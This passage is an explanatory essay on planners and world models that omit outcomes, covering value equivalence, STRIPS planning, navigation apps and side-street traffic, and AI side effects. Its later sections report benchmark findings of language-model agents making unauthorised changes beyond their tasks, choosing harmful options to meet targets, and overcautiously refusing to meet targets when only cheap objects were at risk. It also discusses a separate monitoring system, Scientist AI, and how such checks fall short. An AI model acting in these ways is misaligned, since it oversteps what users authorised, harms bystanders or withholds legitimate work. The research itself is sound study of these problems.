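Many models meet this weaker requirement, even when it applies to every possible policy. The best policy in any of them is also best in the real world. Such a model can predict anything about a feature of the world that never affects the value of any policy. For example, a model of the roads could predict that the hospital will disappear at 8:15 and still rank the roads correctly by travel time. So a user who consults such a model about something that doesn't count towards the score may get a false forecast.

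A model can make accurate forecasts without being useful. Zhu gives the example of a program that converts every situation into the same number. The program can predict the next number perfectly, but that number doesn't help it choose an action.

### Diagrams of what can matter

To test a model for value equivalence, we need to know the true probabilities. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, present tests that need only a diagram of what affects what. A causal influence diagram contains a decision, one or more parts of the score, and other facts about the world. An arrow from one item to another means that the first can affect the second. An arrow into the decision means that the planner observes that fact before it chooses. For a commuter who counts time and money, with the same toll on both roads, the diagram might contain:

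- road → journey time → time score
- road → noise outside the hospital
- toll → money score

Everitt and colleagues prove that the decision can affect the score through a fact only if a path of arrows leads from the decision through that fact to the score. Neither the noise nor the toll is on such a path, because no arrow leads from the noise to the score or from the choice of road to the toll.

The length of the walk to the platform also fails this test, because the commuter's choice of road doesn't affect it, yet leaving it out reversed the ranking. Everitt and colleagues have another test that catches such cases. A fact passes if the planner could ever do better by learning it before choosing. The walk passes because it combines with the journey time to determine whether the commuter catches her train, and her choice of road affects that part of the score. The toll fails because it affects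 only the money score, which is the same whichever road she takes, so learning it in advance wouldn't help her choose.

A fact that a planner ignores can still influence its decision. In one example from Everitt and colleagues, a university program predicts applicants' grades and is scored on accuracy. It observes each applicant's gender and high school. They assume that the quality of the school affects grades, that race affects which school an applicant attended, and that gender has no effect on grades. The program can then ignore gender without losing accuracy, but its best prediction depends on the school, and therefore indirectly on race, which it never observes. Removing the school from the program's inputs also removes the influence of race.

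The diagrams don't show how much a fact matters, so we can't use them to identify differences too small to change the ranking. They are also only as accurate as the designer's understanding of the world. If the designer doesn't know that noise complaints lead to road closures, the diagram will have no arrow from noise to journey time, and noise will wrongly seem irrelevant.

### Planning as if nothing were ever undone

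Programmers have been leaving outcomes out of plans deliberately for over fifty years. In 1971 Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson published STRIPS, a planning program they had developed at the Stanford Research Institute. Its successors still describe actions in much the same way, with three lists. For "drive from home to the depot", these would be:

1. Facts that must already be true: the car is at home.
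2. Facts that become true: the car is at the depot.
3. Facts that stop being true: the car is at home.

The planner assumes that an action changes nothing except its listed effects. Without this assumption, a programmer describing a world with 100 actions and 1,000 facts would need nearly 100,000 statements to list the facts each action leaves unchanged. But the planner also predicts no change when the programmer has forgotten to list an effect. If the programmer leaves out that driving uses fuel, the planner will predict as much fuel at the end of every journey as at the start.

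Many planners omit even more while they search. They drop the third list from every action, so that nothing ever stops being true. Computer scientists call this a delete relaxation. The planner counts the actions it would need in this simplified world and uses that number as *h*, the estimate of how many actions remain, in a search such as A\*. Every real plan also works in the simplified world, so the shortest plan there is never longer than the shortest real plan, and A\* will still find a shortest real plan if *h* is the length of the shortest simplified one. Finding that length can be slow, so Jörg Hoffmann and Bernhard Nebel's influential planner FF (2001) uses any reasonably short plan for the simplified world and gives up this guarantee.

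Suppose a driver at home has to leave a parcel at the depot and come back. One road runs from her home to the depot and another from her home to her office. In the simplified world, once her car has been at home, it still counts as being there after she drives it somewhere else.

| Where the car is, with the parcel on board | Actions really needed | Actions needed if nothing is ever undone |
|---|---|---|
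| Home | 3 | 2 |
| Depot | 2 | 2 |
| Office | 4 | 3 |

From home, the real plan is to drive to the depot, leave the parcel and drive back. The simplified plan omits the drive back because the car is treated as still being at home. The estimate is too low in two of the three cases, but it correctly ranks going to the depot next above going to the office. The omission reduces the gap between these options from two actions to one without reversing their order.

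The method misleads the planner when a resource can run out. Suppose the quickest way to the driver's destination passes through four one-way toll gates, each of which takes one token, and she has three tokens. A free road also leads there in six stages. In the simplified world, she still has a token after she spends it, so the toll route seems to take four actions. The estimate falls to three after the first gate and two after the second. After the third gate, she has no tokens and can't go on or turn back. A search that always follows the lowest estimate will explore the first three gates before it tries the free road.

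The planner uses simplified descriptions of actions only to decide where to search, and it builds and checks the plan with the full descriptions. Leaving outcomes out of the simplified descriptions slows the planner, but even large omissions won't produce a plan that leaves a driver stranded.

### A test that compares rankings

Researchers can also test directly whether a model's omissions matter, by checking whether its ranking of plans matches how well they actually work. Khan, Prasad and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *One Life to Learn* on OneLife, a system that learns how a survival game works from a single attempt at playing it, with no goals or rewards specific to the game. A language model writes small programs to explain the changes observed in the game. Like a STRIPS action, each program has conditions and effects, and predicts nothing else. For example, one program predicts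 how zombies move and another what happens when the player mines stone. The system then learns how much weight to give each program.

OneLife was not very good at predicting the next state. When Khan and colleagues gave it 7 to 11 candidates, one of them true, it rated the true one most likely only 18.7% of the time, compared with 8.5% for random guessing. The states it generated needed almost nine corrections on average, in a game whose state has more than a hundred entries.

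Khan and colleagues then wrote two plans for each of three tasks and ran every plan ten times, both in the real game and in OneLife's model of it.

| Task and measure of success | Plan | Real result | OneLife's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight zombies (damage per second) | Make a sword first | 2.0 | 2.03 |
| | Fight at once | 1.0 | 1.67 |
| Mine stone (stones collected) | Make a pickaxe first | 3.0 | 3.0 |
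| | Mine at once | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Make swords (swords made) | Reuse one crafting table | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| | Build a new table for each sword | 2.0 | 2.0 |

OneLife ranked all three pairs correctly. It greatly overrated the plan to fight at once, but this error narrowed the gap between the two plans by only about two thirds. To rank the plans for making swords, it had to predict that building a table uses up wood. With a delete relaxation, the wood would never have run out, and the two plans would presumably have scored the same.

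The test is too small to prove much, since tossing a coin for each pair would get all three right one time in eight. The researchers also chose pairs in which one plan's real result was at least twice as good as the other's. The result for the zombies suggests that OneLife would make mistakes when the plans are closer. Still, the test measures what a planner needs from a model more directly than the accuracy of next-state predictions does, and researchers could repeat it with hundreds of pairs and narrower gaps.

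### When the goal changes

Whether a planner can ignore an outcome depends on the goal. A program that stores only the mean travel times of two roads may choose the wrong one when a commuter has a train to catch, even if it chose correctly for earlier trips. It has no way to tell from the means alone that they are unsuitable for the new goal, so it would give the wrong answer without warning.

As a precaution, a planner can keep more information than its present goal requires. Walsh and colleagues propose a method that solves several sample tasks and keeps every fact that was relevant to at least one of them. A planner that had practised catching trains as well as minimising mean travel time would have kept the chance of a jam. But they acknowledge that the facts it keeps may not be enough if there were few sample tasks or the new task is unusual.

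Changing the goal can also make an outcome irrelevant. Everitt and colleagues describe a program that recommends posts and is scored by the number of clicks. The posts can change the user's opinions, which affect later clicks, so the program may have to take those changes into account to rank posts correctly. The designers could instead score each post by a separate prediction of whether the user would have clicked on it with their original opinions. The changed opinions then don't affect the score, so the program can rank posts correctly without predicting how they change the user's opinions.

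The theorem of Richens and colleagues suggests that the more goals a planner has to serve, the less information about outcomes its developers can safely discard. A planner for a single goal can be far simpler, but it may be hard to adapt. If the commuter moves near the hospital and wants the quietest road, a year of recorded journey times won't help, and someone will have to measure the noise.

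## Which omitted outcomes can do harm?

An outcome that has no effect on a plan's score can still hurt someone. Suppose route B gains a short cut through side streets that cuts the journey to 35 minutes. Route A still has a mean of 36 minutes, so a planner that minimises mean time now ranks B first. But cars on the side streets expose residents to noise, fumes and danger. Suppose each trip harms the residents as much as three extra minutes of driving would harm the commuter.

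| | Mean time | Cost to residents | Full cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 36 min | 0 | 36 min |
| Route B | 35 min | 3 min | 38 min |

When the harm to residents is counted, A is better by two minutes. The planner made no error by its own score, and better traffic data or a longer search would only confirm its choice. If 1,000 drivers take its advice every morning, they save a total of 1,000 minutes and cause the residents harm equivalent to 3,000 minutes.

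In the table, cars on route A disturb nobody. If the noise outside the hospital harms patients by the equivalent of two and a half minutes per trip, A's total rises to 38.5 minutes and B becomes the better road. A planner that ignores both patients and residents then picks B by luck, while one that counts only the residents picks A.

### Missing from the model or missing from the score

One planner may recommend B because it has no information about the residents. Another may predict that the car will wake three of them but still recommend B because it gives this no weight. Their rankings are the same, but the first planner needs information about the residents, while the second needs to give weight to waking them.

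Adding a weight for lost sleep to the first planner's score has no effect, because the planner has no forecast of lost sleep to weight. Someone has to collect data on noise and extend the model. The second planner already has the forecast, so more data won't help. Someone has to change its score, forbid the side streets, or read the forecast and reject the plan. B leads by only one minute, so counting the harm to residents at more than a third of its full value would put A first.

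In a 1936 essay, *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*, the sociologist Robert Merton examined why people fail to foresee what their actions will do. He began with ignorance and error, which commonly includes assuming that whatever worked before will work again. Another cause is what he called the "imperious immediacy of interest", when people want the intended result so strongly that they don't consider what else their action will bring about.

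Merton thought that people who badly want a result are often biased by that concern and skip the calculations they need. He saw that this isn't inevitable, since they also have good reason to study how to get the result and may do so very carefully. He also warned against assuming that unforeseen consequences are always bad.

A machine can show a similar pattern without any emotion. Grimm and colleagues found that small models often lead to better choices when training lets them ignore details that don't affect the score. The same training can make the models worse at predicting those details.

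### When skill gives a planner a reason to predict harm

Skill at planning gives a planner no reason to predict harm to people its score leaves out, unless those people can affect the score. Even a perfect forecast of the residents' sleep would never change its ranking of the roads. If residents' cars pull out and slow the traffic, a skilled planner has a reason to predict the cars' movements, but it still has no reason to predict the residents' sleep.

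A rare disaster counts against a plan only in proportion to its probability and the size of its penalty in the score. Suppose B, the short cut, causes one death in every ten million trips. If the score treats a fatal crash as a ten-hour delay, the crash adds 0.00006 minutes to B's mean time. If the score instead counts 40 lost years of life, or about 21 million minutes, the crash adds 2.1 minutes, and A scores better than B.

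Even with the second score, the planner may not learn the risk from experience. After a million trips, there is still a 90% chance that it has seen no such crash. The theorem on planners with many goals doesn't guarantee that the planner has learned the risk, because a planner can satisfy the theorem's bound while treating a sufficiently rare event as impossible.

A score can completely leave out effects that occur after the goal is reached. If scoring stops when the commuter gets to her desk, a plan that has her park across the office's fire exit scores no worse, though the exit stays blocked all day. Predicting later effects makes the planner more skilled only if those effects interfere with a later goal, such as having enough fuel to drive home. Some scores count later effects but give them less weight. If a planner multiplies an outcome by 0.9 for every year of delay, a harm 50 years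 away counts for about half of 1% of what it would count for today.

A skilled planner has the strongest reason to forecast how other people will react, because their reactions can decide whether the plan works. Merton's example was Karl Marx's prediction that wealth would become concentrated and workers poorer. Socialist preaching encouraged workers to organise and bargain together, which slowed the trend Marx had predicted. Similarly, if residents are likely to block the short cut, a planner that ignores them will get B's travel time wrong.

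But the planner can have a reason to predict a reaction without having a reason to avoid the harm that provokes it. It could do equally well by finding a route that residents won't notice until it is too late to object, which is what Armstrong feared from a tool with an ambitious goal. Some reactions also come too late to affect the score. If a program scores each trip separately, today's score won't be any lower because angry residents close the road next year.

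### Navigation apps and side streets

Navigation apps are tools in Karnofsky's sense, and they have given residents good reason to complain. *Integrating ethical, societal and environmental issues into algorithm design courses* (2025) lists the harms people may suffer when apps send through-traffic past their homes: jams, noise, pollution, worn-out roads, danger outside schools and queues that obstruct access to hospitals. Residents and local authorities may also have to pay for road repairs.

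*Integration of Information Patterns in the Modeling and Design of Mobility Management* (2017) models how individually sensible advice can produce this traffic. With no apps, most drivers stay on the motorway even when another road is quicker. As more drivers use apps, more of them take the quicker road, until both routes take equally long. The short cut then saves no time, but the extra cars remain on a road that wasn't built for them.

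Some local accounts are severe. *Flooded With Navigation App Users, a Town Closes Its Streets* (Rojc, 2018) reports that some residents of Leonia, New Jersey, couldn't leave their driveways, and that the borough decided to close its streets to drivers from elsewhere. In Brookhaven, Georgia, some residential streets had 45,000 more cars a day after population growth overwhelmed nearby junctions, according to the NZ Herald. Its article cites a city councilman, who said the apps hadn't created the traffic but had given drivers options they wouldn't otherwise have known.

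These accounts don't establish how much of the traffic the apps caused. Waze, one of the main apps, told the Los Angeles Times for its *California Commute* column (2015) that it sent users on varied routes to avoid causing jams. It also said it had seen no data suggesting excessive use of any one residential street. A spokesman for the city's transport department told New Hampshire Public Radio (2016) that he couldn't give any one reason for the increase in cut-through traffic.

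In *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) simulated the morning peak in Florence, Milan and Rome, raising the share of drivers who followed an app's routes from 0% to 100%. The other drivers took roughly the fastest route, with random deviations to represent imperfect knowledge. In heavy traffic, full adoption reduced the number of road segments in use by between 4% and 14%, depending on the city and the app.

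The drivers moved towards main roads, not side streets:

| City | Share of CO₂ emissions on major roads, no app use | Share with full app use |
|---|---|---|
| Florence | 17.6% | 36.3% |
| Milan | 9.9% | 26.4% |
| Rome | 26.0% | 33.7% |

This is evidence against the idea that apps generally push traffic into residential areas. But the simulation may miss the worst cases. Cornacchia and colleagues requested routes for future dates, so the apps based them on typical traffic rather than on a jam or an accident that morning. A short cut past people's homes looks attractive when the main road is jammed. The researchers also couldn't include Waze, and a city-wide average can hide a few badly affected streets.

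The simulation also shows that taking an outcome into account may not be enough to prevent harm if the planner considers one trip at a time. One of the services balances travel time against fuel consumption, yet emissions followed much the same pattern as with the other services. When many cars receive similar advice, they slow one another down and burn more fuel than a forecast for a single car would suggest. In Rome, widespread use of Bing Maps raised average emissions per car by up to 9.1% compared with using no app.

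Residents have found ways to change an app's advice without changing its score. According to New Hampshire Public Radio, some people in Los Angeles reported fake crashes, and Waze began to fight the tactic. Others pressed the city for no-turn signs and speed bumps. A no-turn sign can redirect even a planner with no information about residents, because it makes the short cut illegal. France went further in August 2022 with a decree meant to stop apps from encouraging mass use of secondary roads. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated navigation systems are still wreaking havoc on small towns’ streets* questions whether the decree has affected the apps' calculations.

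### Unrequested changes by language-model agents

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei and colleagues, 2016) treats side effects as a distinct problem. Its best-known example is a robot that knocks over a vase while moving a box across a room. If the reward depends only on the box, breaking the vase doesn't lower the reward. One remedy the paper discusses is a general penalty for changing the surroundings, so that designers don't have to list every object.

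*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) traces the idea's later development. In 2019, researchers penalised agents for making states of the world unreachable, and by 2021 others were training agents to recognise irreversible actions. A penalty of this kind gives a planner a reason to predict that a vase will break, even if nobody mentioned vases. It offers less protection to residents whose street is noisy every morning but quiet by ten, because the noise doesn't make any state unreachable.

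For agents built on language models, the remaining difficulty is deciding what counts as a side effect. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) counts any change the user did not authorise. The researchers wrote 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and listed the authorised changes for each. A program compared this list with what the agent changed, and separately checked whether the agent had achieved the goal.

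In one task, the user asks for a reply to a client's complaint about a software fault, and an open ticket describes the same fault. Four of the eleven models sent the reply and also commented on the ticket, which the user hadn't requested. A test that checked only for the reply would have passed all four.

The models, which included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of 2,211 runs. The figure was 12.8% among runs that achieved the goal, but this is a poor measure of how often agents do harm while succeeding, because it includes 45 tasks with deliberately ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked a question first. The program counted the goal as achieved in all runs of these tasks, even when the agent guessed. Without them, the agents made unauthorised changes in 60 of 1,477 successful runs, or 4.1%.

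Models that were about equally good at the tasks differed greatly in what else they changed. DeepSeek V3.2 achieved the goal in 87.6% of runs and made unauthorised changes in 23.9%, while GPT-5.4 achieved the goal in 88.1% and made unauthorised changes in 7.5%. This fits the argument that skill at reaching a goal gives a planner little reason to attend to anything else.

An unauthorised change isn't necessarily harmful, and a comment on a ticket might help a colleague. But about half of the runs with such changes affected someone outside the workspace, for instance through an email to a customer. The test can't distinguish an agent that never considered who would receive the email from one that did and sent it anyway.

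### Harms that models recognise and choose

*ManagerBench* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) came closer to separating the two. It gave language models the role of a manager with a target to meet, such as a higher crop yield, and a choice between two options. One met the target but harmed people, for example by causing minor injuries among farm workers. The other harmed nobody but gave worse results. In a separate test, the models rated which option was more harmful, from 1 if meeting the target was much more harmful to 4 if neither was more harmful. People's ratings averaged 2.14.

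The last column of the table shows what happened when the researchers added an instruction to achieve the goal because "nothing else matters".

| Model | Harm rating | Chose the safe option | Chose it after the added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 1.07 | 7% | 1% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 1.46 | 56% | 1% |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning effort) | 1.83 | 87% | 76% |
| GPT-4o | 2.49 | 44% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.99 | 96% | 90% |

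Qwen-3-8B rated the harmful options most severely and almost always chose them. Claude Sonnet 4's ratings differed least between the options, and it chose the safe one most often. These models recognised the harm, so the problem was how much weight they gave it. The added instruction resembles Merton's immediacy of interest, in which people fail to think of the consequences, except that these models had just read about them.

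Giving more weight to harm isn't a complete remedy, because a model can apply that weight to the wrong things. In a second set of scenarios, the only damage was to cheap, replaceable objects such as furniture, and the sensible choice was to meet the target. Claude Sonnet 4 met it only 13% of the time, and GPT-5 with high reasoning effort met it 44% of the time.

The scenarios stated the harm in the text, so they couldn't test whether a model would have predicted it unaided. They were also artificial and offered only two options, and the models dated from 2024 and 2025. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) adds that the rate of harmful choices doesn't explain why models make them. It proposes studying each choice as a trade-off between the importance of the goal and the severity of the harm, which would help researchers find out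 how much each affects the choice.

### Does asking first change the plan?

If a model already has the relevant forecast, prompting it to state that forecast before acting might improve the plan. *Task Success Is Not Enough* reports a related experiment on 115 of its harder tasks. One added prompt told the agent to list every change it intended to make before making any. Another told it to stop and ask the user before contacting outsiders or changing something the user hadn't named. The table gives the share of runs with unauthorised changes, then the share that achieved the goal.

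| Model | Usual prompt | List changes first | Stop and ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 18.3% / 95.7% | 13.0% / 91.3% | 5.2% / 79.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 25.2% / 93.9% | 20.0% / 87.0% | 12.2% / 80.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 24.3% / 97.4% | 13.0% / 95.7% | 7.0% / 84.3% |

Listing the changes helped a little, and only Qwen's improvement was statistically significant. Stopping to ask helped all three models, but they finished fewer tasks. Asking also leaves the user, rather than the model, to foresee the consequences.

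Neither prompt included a question about what would follow from a change. An agent can list "comment on the ticket" without predicting who will read the comment or how they will respond, so the effect of asking about consequences is still uncertain. More time to think isn't a reliable substitute. In tests by Simhi and colleagues, GPT-5 chose the safe option 89% of the time with low reasoning effort and 87% with high. Gemini-2.5-Pro improved from 34% to 56% when the researchers removed a tight limit on its reasoning, but the limited version often failed to answer in the required form, which lowered its score.

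### A separate forecaster of harm

Developers could have a separate system predict harm instead of relying on the planner to do it. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose one called "Scientist AI", which they would train to explain observations and not to pursue goals. Its world model would generate theories that might explain the data, and its "inference machine" would answer questions by averaging over those theories, weighted by their probability.

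The system could then check what another AI proposes to do:

1. It works out the plausible interpretations of a safety rule.
2. It estimates the probability that the proposed action would violate at least one of them.
3. If the probability is above a set threshold, it rejects the action.

Suppose the rule is "do not harm the residents" and the threshold is 5%. If only injuries count as harm, a trip on route B has a tiny chance of causing harm. On another interpretation, lost sleep also counts, and the trip has a 30% chance of causing that. The system rejects B because the chance of violating the rule on this plausible interpretation is above the threshold.

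This arrangement is attractive because the forecaster is trained for a different objective from the planner's. Predicting lost sleep doesn't help a planner minimise travel time, but it does help a system explain its data if the data include residents' complaints.

One objection is that such a system predicts only the harms that people ask about. If the rule mentions only injuries and property damage, the system will report a low risk for B even if its world model represents the noise perfectly. A user may then mistake a low probability of injury for a low probability of any harm.

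A broader rule such as "do no harm" partly addresses this, since lost sleep is a harm on some readings of it. But almost any action violates some reading of the rule, so the system would reject nearly everything unless someone limited the readings it treats as plausible. That person would then have to think of the harms in advance. No wording helps if the world model has no information about the harm, for instance because nobody recorded it.

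Checking one action at a time can also miss risks that accumulate. With a threshold of 1%, the system would approve 1,000 actions that each carry a 0.5% chance of serious harm. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one causes serious harm is over 99%. To catch this, someone would have to assess the combined risk of all 1,000 actions.

Finding out whether a forecast could do harm through people's reactions to it takes a separate question. Bengio and colleagues worry that a system could influence events through its predictions, so they suggest asking it what would happen if its answer had no effect on the world. That forecast leaves out what people do after reading it, so it would miss the death of the patient who believed his prognosis. To address this, they propose having a second copy of the system assess whether showing people the first copy's answer could do harm.

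Scientist AI is a research plan, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether it could guarantee safety against a powerful agent that hides its goals. They also warn that asking the system to write plans itself could bring back some of the dangers of an agent. In the short term, they suggest adapting existing language models to do the checking. Simhi and colleagues' results give this some support, because even models that usually chose the harmful option could identify it when that was their only task. But those models judged harms that someone had already written down.
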